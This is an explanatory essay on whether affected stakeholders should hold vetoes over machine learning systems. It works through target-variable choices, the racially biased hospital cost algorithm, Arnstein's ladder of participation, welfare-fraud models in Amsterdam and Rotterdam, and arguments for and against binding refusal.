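# Stakeholder Vetoes over Machine Learning Systems: Who Holds Them and How They Work

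## What there is to veto in a machine learning project

A stakeholder veto over a machine learning system is a right to block a decision that other people want to make about that system. In machine learning, a computer derives a rule, called a model, from past examples instead of following one written by a programmer. Companies and public bodies use these models for tasks such as ranking patients, job applicants and benefit claims. A stakeholder is anyone who builds, commissions, uses or is affected by such a system. *Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power* (Data & Society, 2023) points out that the people most affected by policing technology are often not its users. Some researchers, unions and community groups argue that affected people should be able to block a system, both while its builders define the problem and when an organisation wants to put it to use.

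That proposal is hard to judge without knowing what there is to block. Most of what can be blocked comes well before the decision to switch a system on.

### From an aim to a model

Suppose a city receives 10,000 benefit applications a year and suspects fraud in a few hundred of them. It cannot check every application, so it wants a model to rank them by how suspicious they look, and its investigators will start at the top.

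"Find the fraud" is an aim, and a computer cannot learn it until somebody has settled what to predict or optimise, for whom, from which data, and what to do with the output. Together these choices make up the problem specification. (Researchers mostly call it problem formulation.)

The choice that usually matters most is the target variable, the measurable quantity that developers train a model to predict. It often stands in for the thing people care about. The city has no record of whether an applicant meant to deceive, but it does have a file of investigations that ended in an order to repay money, so a data scientist will probably train the model to predict those. An applicant who misread a form then counts the same as one who forged a payslip. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives an example from hiring, where a company might define a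 "good" employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, that definition puts them at a disadvantage even when they outperform their colleagues at everything else.

Stakeholders can also veto whose past cases the model learns from and which facts about those people it may use. Rotterdam's welfare department, for example, scored people on their mental health history, their relationships and the languages they speak, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

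Past decisions also affect the outcomes recorded in the data. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, describe this problem in child welfare, where staff decide which reports of possible neglect to follow up. Staff want to know E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention for a child with recorded features X. A model trained on all past cases instead estimates E[Y | X], which includes the outcomes of children whom services helped, so a child who would do badly without help can look safe. One remedy is to train only on cases that got no intervention. This works if no unrecorded factor influenced both the decision and the outcome, and if the data include comparable children who got no intervention.

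The objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down, and it sets how much each type of mistake counts. Counting all errors equally is also a choice. Someone then has to choose how many cases to act on. Suppose 300 of the city's 10,000 applications are fraudulent. If investigators check the top 500 and find 150 of the 300, then 30% of their checks find fraud (the "precision" at 500), the city catches half of all fraud (the "recall" at 500), and 350 honest applicants are investigated. If they check the top 1,000, they might find 210. Recall rises to 70%, precision falls to 21%, and 790 honest applicants are investigated. Those extra 500 checks catch 60 more fraud cases and subject 440 more honest applicants to investigation.

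Statistics can't settle whether that is worth it. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) treats how many cases to act on as a political and institutional decision, for which the data scientist lays out the options and their consequences. The city could record its decision as a value target, which is a goal, limit or trade-off that the system has to meet, such as investigating no more than 400 honest applicants per year.

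The ceiling means little until the city has also decided what happens after a flag. The same score could trigger a phone call from a caseworker, which is a nuisance, or a frozen payment, which can mean missed rent.

Deployment means using the system on real cases. It includes pilots, the launch, extensions to new groups and major updates. A more basic decision is whether to have a model at all. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) searches the development process for decisions that a public could make collectively, and acknowledges that in some contexts people may find any use of AI harmful or unethical. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

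### The algorithm that predicted cost

A US health-care algorithm shows how much can depend on the target variable. Hospitals and insurers used it to pick patients for "high-risk care management", programmes that give people with complex needs extra nursing attention and appointment slots. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

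The algorithm did not use race. Its makers had trained it to predict the coming year's medical costs, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Obermeyer and colleagues also found that Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They point to barriers in getting care and reduced trust in the health system, among other likely reasons. Because the algorithm used cost to measure need, it underestimated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients.

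The figure usually quoted from the study comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the difference in health disappeared, which raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. No model they trained came close to that share. Their experiment on the target variable is more informative about vetoes, because they trained three new models in the same way and changed only what each one predicted.

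| Target variable | Black patients in the highest-risk group | Share of all costs that the group accounts for | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models perform reasonably well by ordinary measures. Which one is right depends on what the programme is for. The researchers grant that predicting cost was defensible, since the programme exists partly to save money and the whole industry predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* criticises the choice more strongly, and adds that cost would have passed a conventional validity check because it is easy to measure and is a reliable record of how much care people use.

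Doctors' decisions about whom to enrol did little to correct the problem. They could consider any patient above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been picked at random. Changing the target did much more. The manufacturer reproduced the bias on 3.7 million of its own patients, and a new target that combined health with cost cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

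A patients' group with a veto might have caught this, since objecting to ranking sick people by expense takes no knowledge of statistics. But cost and illness are closely correlated, and the racial gap became visible only after researchers linked the scores to health records. Without that data, the group might well have approved the algorithm.

### Where target variables come from

Choosing a target because data for it are already available seems to be normal practice. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care for *Measurement as Bricolage*. Most started with the data they had and adjusted the target until it was good enough, rather than starting with a concept and collecting data to capture it, as in textbook measurement. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for this kind of making do.

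Participants weighed five criteria for a target: validity (whether it captures what they meant to measure), predictive performance, simplicity, the resources required, and how easily it would carry over to other places. They often accepted lower validity to save money or reduce complexity, whereas one data scientist set a firm minimum for predictive performance (0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

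One data scientist set out to predict heart problems in diabetics, found this difficult, and switched to kidney function because it was closely tied to the measurements in the data. Another suggested defining success at university as a grade average above 3.0 because other teams had done so. A third measured students' "academic work ethic" as the gap between their actual grades and the grades that their test scores predicted. One went through 20 to 30 rounds with a vet to pin down what counts as a disease in pets. One abandoned a model for coeliac disease that had seemed accurate, after noticing that its training data covered only patients who already looked sick to a doctor, when the clinic meant to use it on everybody.

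The study's fifteen participants were recruited through the researchers' professional networks, so it cannot show how common this is. Still, a target variable that changes during a project is hard for stakeholders to veto. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends that problem formulation begin before anyone looks at data, with key stakeholders discussing goals, success criteria and risks. Guerdan and colleagues doubt that a team can usefully fix its target that early. They recommend setting minimum standards for each criterion at the start, so that nobody lowers them later to rescue a project. The two recommendations are compatible if stakeholders approve the standards first and review the target again whenever it changes. This is part of the case for decision gates, which are fixed points that a project cannot pass without the required consent.

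Language models now make some of these choices, but not reliably. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for settings where past decisions distort the records. Without a hint in the prompt, none of the six models they tested in August 2026 dealt with the distortion in child welfare or health care. Five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health-care responses. The newer models got it right almost every time once the prompt described the intervention and the intended use, so somebody has to tell them the purpose.

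People may not notice the gap, so a target variable can now enter a project without anyone having thought about it. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study in which expert analysts followed their AI agent's randomly assigned preference in 86% of choices, such as which outcome measure and target population to use. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 AI agents the same stock-market data and the same six hypotheses, and the agents differed substantially in what they chose to measure.

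### What a veto is

Seven groups have a say in the city's fraud model: people who apply for benefits, a disability organisation, a migrants' organisation, the caseworkers who handle applications, the finance department, the data protection officer (who checks that the city obeys privacy law), and a panel of randomly chosen residents.

A veto is a right to stop a decision that others want to make, but not to impose an alternative. A veto holder is the person, group or body that may use the veto, alone or jointly with others. If the migrants' organisation holds a veto over the data and blocks the use of data on languages spoken, the city has to leave that data out, but the organisation cannot dictate what the city uses instead.

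Consultation is weaker than a veto because the city can disregard the views it asks for, which is the main reason advocates want something more. A vote binds the city, but six groups can outvote the disability organisation, whereas its veto stands even if all six oppose it.

An individual opt-out protects one applicant while the model continues to rank everyone else, and in fraud detection, opting out may make an applicant look suspicious. An appeal comes even later and tests only one decision. An applicant who wins gets the payment back, but the target variable behind the flag does not change. Appeals also do not seem to reassure benefit recipients much. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not overcome recipients' basic rejection of it.

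The standard scheme for sorting such arrangements comes from American urban policy. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) drew on Model Cities, a federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods, and on other federal programmes. The ladder has eight rungs, ordered by how much power citizens have over the result. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, do not count as participation. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are "tokenism", in which officials may listen to people, or even give them seats on a board, but keep the right to decide. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

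Vetoes appear on two of the upper rungs of Arnstein's ladder. In Philadelphia, her example of partnership, a residents' council held five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, and the city's agency had to settle any differences with the residents before sending a plan to the city council. Under delegated power, groups too embittered to plan jointly with city hall have the option of separate bodies for citizens and officials, with a citizen veto if negotiation fails. Residents did not have the final say in either case, because city councils held a final veto over every Model Cities plan. Richmond, California, had agreed to a citizens' counter-veto, but its terms were ambiguous and nobody had tested it.

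A veto doesn't quite fit on Arnstein's ladder, which ranks arrangements by citizens' share of power, because it lets citizens block any proposal but not decide what should happen instead. Philadelphia's residents could also draw up their own plans, and they had more than $20,000 a month to pay for organisers and planners, so it is hard to know how much of their influence came from the veto.

Work on AI now refers to the ladder too. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, take up Arnstein's complaint about participation without power and warn of "participation-washing", where a project uses people's involvement to achieve aims someone else had already set.

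### Five choices the city's groups might contest

Amsterdam is a real counterpart to the invented city. It built a model to help decide which welfare applications to investigate, and a citizen council gave input on the model's design and use, according to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024). On Arnstein's ladder that is consultation, however valuable the input. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city went to great lengths to make the system fair and was confident that it had succeeded. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary, the city revised the model after tests showed bias, found in a live pilot that some biases remained, including one against women, and scrapped the system. Nobody outside the city government needed a veto for that. Rotterdam is a less reassuring case. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*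 reports that Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

In the invented city, the seven groups might fight over these choices:

1. What the model predicts. The finance department wants it to predict any overpayment, since the money is gone whatever the reason. The disability organisation objects that people with complicated circumstances make more mistakes on forms, and that this target treats a mistake as fraud.
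2. Which data it uses. The migrants' organisation wants languages and country of birth left out. The data protection officer doubts that the city may reuse health records it collected for another purpose.
3. How many applications to check. Finance prefers the top 1,000 and applicants would accept 500 at most. The residents' panel could go either way.
4. What a flag leads to. Caseworkers can live with a list of people to phone, but not with a system that freezes payments before anyone has read the file.
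5. Whether to extend a pilot. After six months in one district the city wants to go citywide, and the applicants want to see the error rates for each group first.

These disputes affect one another, so a group that blocks one choice will often be bargaining over another. Applicants who would block a model that freezes payments might accept 1,000 checks a year if each check is only a phone call. The migrants' organisation may care less about the input data once it has seen good error rates from the pilot.

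## Why a veto and not only a consultation

Advocates of stakeholder vetoes think that advice gives people too little influence over machine learning systems. Their reasons come from several lines of work, and together they make an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever specifies a system settles questions on which people's values differ.
2. No technical method settles those questions for everyone.
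3. People who bear the harm know things that developers do not.
4. Organisations can ignore advice at no cost.
5. So affected people need a power to block.

All four premises are at least partly true, but most of them support weaker remedies about as well as they support a veto.

### Contested values and the limits of technical methods

The US hospital algorithm is good evidence that specification settles contested values, since the hospital could not have determined by measurement whether its programme existed to save money or to help the sickest. But plenty of machine learning involves no such dispute, and few people would want a veto over a spam filter. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), who argues for binding democratic control of AI in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, concedes that the term "AI system" covers thousands of algorithms, many of them relatively unimportant.

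No technical method settles these questions for everyone, partly because of arithmetic. Suppose the invented city has 1,000 benefit applicants with irregular earnings, 80 of whom are committing fraud, and 1,000 with steady wages, 40 of whom are committing fraud. In both groups, the model catches half of the fraud, and a quarter of its flags are correct. It flags 160 people with irregular earnings, of whom 120 are honest, and 80 people with steady wages, of whom 60 are honest. An honest person therefore faces a 13% chance of an investigation if their earnings are irregular (120 out of 920), but a 6% chance if their wages are steady (60 out of 960). The city can equalise those chances only by letting the share of fraud caught or the share of correct flags differ between the groups. Better data won't remove this conflict unless the model becomes perfect.

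Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020) say in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that the trade-offs in defining fairness mathematically, which Alexandra Chouldechova demonstrated in a 2017 paper, require moral deliberation. They also describe a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to search a set of public arrest photos for members of Congress. Of the members Rekognition wrongly matched, 40% were people of colour, a disproportionate share. The ACLU concluded that the service was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than Amazon recommends for such a risky task.

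On their reading, Amazon judged the service by its agreements with customers, while the ACLU judged it by the protection owed to anyone the police might misidentify. A more accurate system would produce fewer false matches, but the two sides could still disagree about whose standard applies.

So somebody has to choose, but neither the arithmetic nor the Rekognition dispute shows that the people affected should make the choice rather than, say, an elected council.

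### Options "on a par"

A longer version of the paper, by Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), has the most developed account of why these choices are hard. It uses the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of parity. Two options are on a par when they matter to a similar degree, but neither is better and they are not equal. The 2020 version gives the example of choosing between a banana and a donut for breakfast. Nutrition and taste have no common unit, yet someone on a diet can still make a sensible choice.

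When two options are on a par, a small improvement to one usually leaves the choice as hard as before, whereas it would break a tie between equals. Freezing suspicious payments saves the city money, and phoning applicants first spares honest people a missed rent payment. If freezing saved slightly more than expected, the city would be no closer to a decision.

Chang argued that a person can resolve a hard choice by committing to one side of it, and that the commitment itself becomes a reason. Dobbe and colleagues apply this idea to many stakeholders with different interests and unequal power, which they say makes hard choices political. This step matters most for a veto, but it is also the least developed part of the theory. Unlike a dieter who commits to eating the banana, a finance department that commits to recovering money makes a choice whose results fall on other people, the applicants.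 That gives applicants a claim to take part in the decision, but under parity no common scale shows that either their reasons or the city's outweigh the other's.

Dobbe and colleagues then ask why words such as "safe" are so hard to define precisely. They use the puzzle of a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time. At some point it is no longer a heap, but nobody can say at which grain. Philosophers have three main accounts of this vagueness, and the paper links each one to a way of building AI.

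Epistemicists believe that an exact number of grains makes a heap and that people don't know the number. Applied to AI, this means that disagreement is a lack of information. Developers can fix it through preference learning, in which a system infers what people want from their behaviour. Dobbe and colleagues object that behaviour can be hard to observe and that observing it may amount to surveillance. Behaviour can also be misleading. A benefit claimant who never complains may be satisfied, or may be afraid of losing the payment.

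According to ontic incomparabilism, even someone who knew everything about the universe could not find an exact number, because there is none. The matching position in ethics is value pluralism, the view that no single scheme can rank all human values. Value pluralists tend to favour refusal, the outright rejection of a specification as unsuitable, which makes this the account closest to a veto.

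Semantic indeterminists think that a heap is whatever a community agrees to call one, so two communities can draw the line in different places without either being wrong. Dobbe and colleagues see this attitude in research on algorithmic fairness, which has produced many definitions of fairness and tools for checking whether outcomes are equitable. They object that this approach postpones the hard part, because designers or stakeholders still have to decide whose definition counts.

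They conclude that developers need several kinds of feedback, and they add one more, which is dissent.

### Dissent as feedback

Cybernetics studies how systems respond to feedback, which is information about the results of past actions that guides later ones. Dobbe and colleagues define dissent as deliberate feedback that falls outside the range of earlier inputs and challenges the basis of a consensus. Suppose the city asks applicants whether they would rather hear about an investigation by letter or by phone. If an applicant instead writes "you should not be scoring us at all," the city learns of an objection that neither answer could have expressed.

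The idea comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's 2006 article on the epistemology of democracy (how democracies acquire and use knowledge). As Dobbe and colleagues present it, dissent signals that a law is faulty and needs amending or rejecting. For Anderson, dissent restrains the majority and also keeps decision-making "deliberative", so that people treat a policy as an experiment they may have to revise.

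This supports a veto only indirectly. If dissent is valuable for the information it contains, a city that listens well gets the full value without anyone blocking anything. A veto becomes important when the city has reasons not to act on what it hears, because information alone doesn't make it act.

The paper identifies a dilemma at each stage of development. When a team first defines the problem, the dilemma is between inclusion and resolution. The team needs to include enough perspectives, and share decision-making power widely enough, to earn trust, but it also has to finish with feasible requirements and a clear division of responsibilities. Dobbe and colleagues propose settling in advance any disagreement that would prevent the system from operating successfully, and leaving the others for stakeholders to judge in light of their own concerns. The city would have to decide before launch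 whether a flag can freeze a payment, while the script for phone calls could wait. This is sensible, but the city's seven groups may not agree on which disagreements can wait. Giving them all vetoes makes the dilemma worse, because each additional holder adds a perspective but can also end the project.

At deployment, the dilemma is between what the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. People can leave a system that treats them badly, or they can stay and try to change it. Dobbe and colleagues observe that the need for voice has grown as social media platforms have become harder to leave. The same reasoning applies more strongly to public services, because somebody who needs welfare benefits can't apply to another city instead. The case for a veto is therefore stronger for public services than for products that people can decline to buy.

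The paper only briefly discusses whether to build a system at all. It says that if disagreement and dissent persist, "the option of not designing the system should be preserved". This keeps the option open but gives no dissenter the right to choose it. The paper also calls for channels through which stakeholders can dissent, and for democratic procedures with forms of oversight and dissent that have "teeth". A veto would qualify, but so might a regulator with the power to issue fines. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, likewise ask for "meaningful forms of dissent across affected communities", which is less than a right to block.

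Other writers do want that right. *The urban right to AI* (2026) treats participation as a "power right" that would let communities change a system's objectives, restrict its uses or have it decommissioned. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) would give affected groups authority over the thresholds that a high-risk system must meet before deployment, and would write that authority into contracts, procurement rules or law. In Superrr's *No to progress at any cost*, the campaigner Sarah Chander objects that people have no right to review and revoke technology, and the piece calls for processes of "feedback, evaluation and veto".

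### What people outside the development team know

Raji and Dobbe describe a cancer-treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson, in which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million over five years. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so the system drew on official guidelines and journal articles. Its recommendations were often too general for clinical practice, and no doctor was confident enough to use it on real patients before the programme shut down.

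The doctors could see problems that the developers had missed. They also had something close to a veto, since a tool that advises doctors is useless if no doctor will consult it. Patients and benefit applicants rarely have that power.

Still, people who live with a system do not automatically know what is wrong with it. They may know that caseworkers treat a late form as a sign of guilt, or that a frozen payment leads to an eviction notice within weeks. They usually can't see statistical patterns across thousands of cases, such as the racial gap in the hospital algorithm. Local knowledge is most directly a reason to ask people early and take their answers seriously. It justifies a veto only if organisations would otherwise fail to act on those answers.

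### Does it cost anything to ignore advice?

There is reason to think that many organisations would. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) cites Delgado and colleagues' review of 80 participatory AI projects, and argues that participants in many such efforts contribute to the design but have little say over the agenda. They help to improve a system that somebody else has already decided to build. The anthropologist Sareeta Amrute makes a similar complaint in *Can an algorithmic system produce dissent?*, writing that most accountability processes rely on companies' generosity both to carry out the audit and to act on it.

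Ignoring people can have consequences for an organisation. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 cases in which an organisation had abandoned a system. Feedback from stakeholders contributed in about half of them (the paper gives both 45 and 48). This feedback was often a backlash on social media, criticism from advocacy groups or an investigation by journalists.

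Less encouragingly, organisations dropped 77 of the 91 systems (85%) only after deployment, when people had already had to live with them. The database also relies on public reports, which rarely cover early decisions, so it can't show how often advice stops a project before launch or fails to.

Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 practitioners, who reported 12 abandoned projects and 5 that went ahead although the respondent thought they should have stopped. One respondent had warned about hallucinations (false statements that a language model generates), but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". The survey is small, but it shows that even warnings from inside a project can have no effect.

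Public pressure can also wear off. Malta halted a video-surveillance programme called Safe City, but years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, where one of them had killed a woman, but kept operating them in Pittsburgh.

Advice is easy to ignore until it attracts publicity, and a group of benefit applicants may never attract any. The best reason to prefer a veto to consultation backed by protest is that a veto would work before deployment and would not depend on publicity.

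A veto is one of several ways to make advice hard to ignore. Netflix ran a competition to improve its recommendations using customers' viewing records, and cancelled a planned successor after a privacy lawsuit. Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have been so willing to compromise if US law had not given video records unusually strong protection. A suspensive veto, which can delay a decision or force its reconsideration but cannot block it permanently, would also make advice harder to ignore. So would an independent regulator. Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests one with the power to halt or restrict particular AI systems, modelled on the "control" branch of government proposed by the Chinese statesman Sun Yat-sen. Such a regulator could block a harmful system without affected people holding a veto themselves.

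### A proposed veto over military uses

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue for a formal veto over the military use of AI research. They argue that universities and laboratories produce many ethics statements and impact assessments, but nobody has the authority to stop a harmful use. Responsibility is spread across researchers, universities, funders and contractors, so each can blame the others. An institution that holds back loses money to competitors that don't.

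Their remedy is a legally protected veto over the transfer and deployment of research. They say it should not cover inquiry or publication, although their sample grant condition would require a review before publication as well. Only conditions set in advance would trigger the veto, such as credible evidence of military integration or of surveillance aimed at marginalised groups. A committee would decide, and there would be a right of appeal and protection against retaliation. For surveillance systems, representatives of the surveilled communities would have as much power on the committee as technical experts and ethicists.

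An appendix contains a small mathematical model of why ethics review fails without a veto. Let *n* be the number of actors in the chain from research to use. Each actor carries an equal share of the responsibility, 1/*n*, and has to coordinate with the *n* − 1 others, each of whom coordinates with probability α. Enforceability, written ρ, is the actor's share multiplied by the probability that all the others coordinate:

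ρ = αⁿ⁻¹ / *n*

The default values are six actors and a coordination probability of 0.95. The chance that the other five actors all coordinate is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. Dividing by six gives an enforceability of about 0.13.

The model sets ρ = 1 for a veto by assumption. The equation for the veto case doesn't include *n*, α or anything about how a veto would work. In reality, a veto holder would face the same chain of actors, some of whom might evade the decision or wait until it lapsed. Without a veto, most of the shortfall in ρ comes from dividing responsibility by six rather than from failures to coordinate. Even with perfect coordination, ρ would be only 1/6, or about 0.17.

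The model's treatment of competition has the same weakness. An institution chooses a level of restraint *r* between 0 and 1. It gains prestige from restraint, incurs a penalty that rises with the square of *r*, and gains funding by being less restrained while its competitors hold back. If all institutions behave alike, the default values give *r* = 0.3 / (0.8 + 2 × 0.6) = 0.15. With a veto, the modeller sets *r* directly.

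The last step calculates harm as 100 × (1 − *D* × ρ × *r*), where *D* is the amount of ethics documentation, from 0 to 1. With full documentation, harm is about 98 without a veto, but with one it falls to 10 if restraint is set to 0.9 and to 90 if restraint is set to 0.1. The formula has no term for benefits, so it counts no loss from a wrongful block, which stops a system that would have done more good than harm.

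The equations clearly express the claim that responsibility is hard to enforce when it is divided, and that a binding veto would concentrate it. But they can't support this claim, because anyone who doubts that a veto would bind has no reason to accept ρ = 1.

The precedents Sahoo and colleagues offer are better evidence. Since the Tuskegee scandal, in which US officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, researchers have needed an institutional review board's approval before starting federally funded research on people in the United States. Sahoo and colleagues credit the boards with making abuses on that scale rare, but admit that the boards vary in quality, that the universities housing them can capture them, and that they have no say over how others use the findings.

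Their other precedents are export controls and the inspection of nuclear sites. The nuclear regime has been only partly successful. The number of nuclear-armed states has grown from five to nine, although forecasts had put it above 20. These cases suggest that binding refusal can restrain dangerous activities. They are weaker evidence that affected people should hold that power, since governments grant export licences, nuclear inspectors refer violations to the UN Security Council, and community representatives are only some of the members of a review board.

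### The harm in leaving things as they are

A veto favours the status quo, and the status quo also hurts people. If applicants block the city's fraud model, investigators will keep choosing cases by hunch, perhaps with prejudices nobody has measured. A veto can also block improvements. The hospital algorithm became less biased after a major update revised its target, and a group with a veto over updates could have blocked that change. Chappidi and Singh note that abandoning a well-designed system can mean losing real benefits, and they cite research in which members of the public worried about that loss.

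Dobbe and colleagues quote the researcher Ben Green's remark that "to remain apolitical is itself a political stance", because it preserves existing arrangements. A veto is also a political stance, because whoever blocks a system is choosing what happens without it. They should have to defend that choice too.

Advocates can reply that wrongly blocking a system is easier to correct than wrongly deploying one. A city can propose a blocked system again next year with changes, but a deployed system may have permanent effects. Bogiatzis-Gibbons describes a US state that withdrew an error-prone fraud detection system but was left with social work that was still automated and deskilled. This is a fair point about institutions, but it is less persuasive to a patient who needed extra care this year and didn't get it because a system was blocked.

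How much the objection matters depends on how many proposed systems are harmful and how well veto holders can identify them. Suppose that eight of ten proposed systems would each do one unit of good and the other two would each do two units of harm. If all ten go ahead, the net benefit is four units. A veto that stops both harmful systems adds four units, and each wrongful block subtracts one. The holders could therefore wrongly block up to four good systems before the veto did more harm than good. If only one of the ten were harmful, the limit would be two wrongful blocks. Nobody has the data to do this calculation for real systems, because incident databases collect systems that caused trouble and few records exist of good systems that were blocked.

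### When a few people block a benefit to many

Adding up units also hides who gains and who loses. Suppose the fraud model would save every taxpayer a little money but put several hundred honest applicants through an investigation. A veto would let the applicants deny the majority its savings, but without one the majority could impose the investigations on them. Each arrangement favors one group, so the objection that a minority could block a benefit to others does not by itself show that the majority should prevail.

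The reason for blocking matters. Disabled applicants who veto a payment freeze because it could cost them their homes have a much better claim than a group that dislikes computers. Sahoo and colleagues therefore limit the veto to serious dangers defined in advance. A group might also threaten to block a harmless system to win an unrelated concession, a problem that the design of the blocking rule has to address.

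### The better mandate of elected bodies

Voters choose the city council. Nobody elected the migrants' organisation, so why should it be able to stop something that the council wants?

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) argues that widening participation in AI decisions doesn't answer any demand for legitimacy, overlaps with existing institutions and consumes resources in ways that lead to injustice. Himmelreich also argues that it creates moral blind spots of its own and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it, and proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic instead. Birhane and colleagues are much more sympathetic to participation, but they agree that some decisions belong to democratic institutions and laws, and that participatory exercises run by private companies cannot replace democratic politics.

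There are several replies. Bogiatzis-Gibbons points out that deliberative bodies such as citizens' assemblies often get their legitimacy from a statute and are limited in time or purpose. A law could create a veto in the same way, with the elected body deciding who holds it and what it covers. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* argues that calls for external democratic control underestimate how much AI influences democratic processes themselves. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reject eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions but grant that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

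The most practical reply is that elected politicians often don't make the decision. A council may approve a budget for fraud prevention and never hear about the target variable. Bogiatzis-Gibbons wants governments to need express legal authority before using predictive systems, rather than buying them as they would word-processing software. This would give elected politicians much of the control they lack, without giving a veto to anyone outside government. Councils can block technology when they choose to. Amrute counts more than a dozen North American cities, including San Francisco, that have banned facial recognition.

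Elections give less protection to people who cannot vote. Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that states are very unlikely to give non-citizens the vote, and some of the city's benefit applicants will be non-citizens. These applicants cannot vote out a council that treats them badly, so a veto for the migrants' organisation would give them some protection that elections don't.

The objection is serious when a group wants to block an elected council, but much weaker when it wants to block a company, whose managers weren't elected either. With a council, an override, which lets another body set the veto aside, would leave the final decision with elected politicians, much as in the Model Cities programme. But the affected group could then only delay and embarrass the council, not stop it.

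### Expertise, and what comes after a refusal

Most benefit applicants could not say whether a model's precision is acceptable, let alone whether its training data are biased, but Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that they don't have to. Lay people can decide which values a system should embody and question what experts say about its effects, with help from an expert secretariat. They should hear from experts who disagree with one another, since a single group of advisers could steer the decision.

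That answer works well for deciding whether a flag should freeze a payment, but less well for target variables. Bogiatzis-Gibbons would generally keep the details of design out of public control, and says that people need not choose accuracy metrics or training sets. But the hospital algorithm caused harm through a design choice that looked technical. To catch such choices, lay veto holders need someone who has access to the data and can run the analysis for them.

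Some evidence suggests that lay people can do more than refuse. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) collected their ideas for reducing the harms of AI in news. Some participants wanted bans, but others proposed that publishers audit their algorithms and employ people to check AI-generated content, and that schools teach digital literacy. One idea was to tax companies' use of AI to encourage them to employ people. These are sensible policy suggestions, but making them is easier than evaluating a particular model.

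A last objection is that refusal alone does not produce a better design, because a veto holder has no right to put such suggestions into effect. Dobbe and colleagues call it a major open question whether refusal can lead to a fairer society without other forms of feedback. Sahoo and colleagues concede that a veto would not redistribute research funding or make universities more democratic.

Refusal can at least prompt a revision. After controversy, the recruitment company HireVue removed facial analysis from its screening algorithm and kept using the rest. The company decided what to change, so the revised product was not necessarily a good one. A group that wants more than the removal of the worst feature needs a way to develop alternatives. Philadelphia's residents had one when Model Cities money paid for their own planners.

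## Deciding which choices can be blocked, and when

People who want a better system, and not only the removal of its worst feature, can change the most before it is built. If groups in a city object to a proposed system's aim at that stage, the city can still choose a different project. Once the model is running, veto holders can do little more than have it switched off, and by then people may depend on it. An organisation that grants a veto therefore has to decide when the holders may use it.

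### When organisations stop systems now

Governments and companies mostly stop systems late. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 automated decision systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Of these, 31 ended after they had gone into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition. Excluding those 18, 72% of the cancellations came after the system had gone into use.

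In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) built timelines of 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which had succeeded, mostly after deployment. In a typical campaign, people discover a system or its harms, investigate, publicise what they find and argue with the owners, who then repair the system, abandon it or do nothing. Discovery can take a long time. Pittsburgh tried out a predictive policing model for over a year before a public report revealed it. Publicity sometimes worked quickly. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting a system to predict child maltreatment, and decided to halt it two weeks after an Associated Press story.

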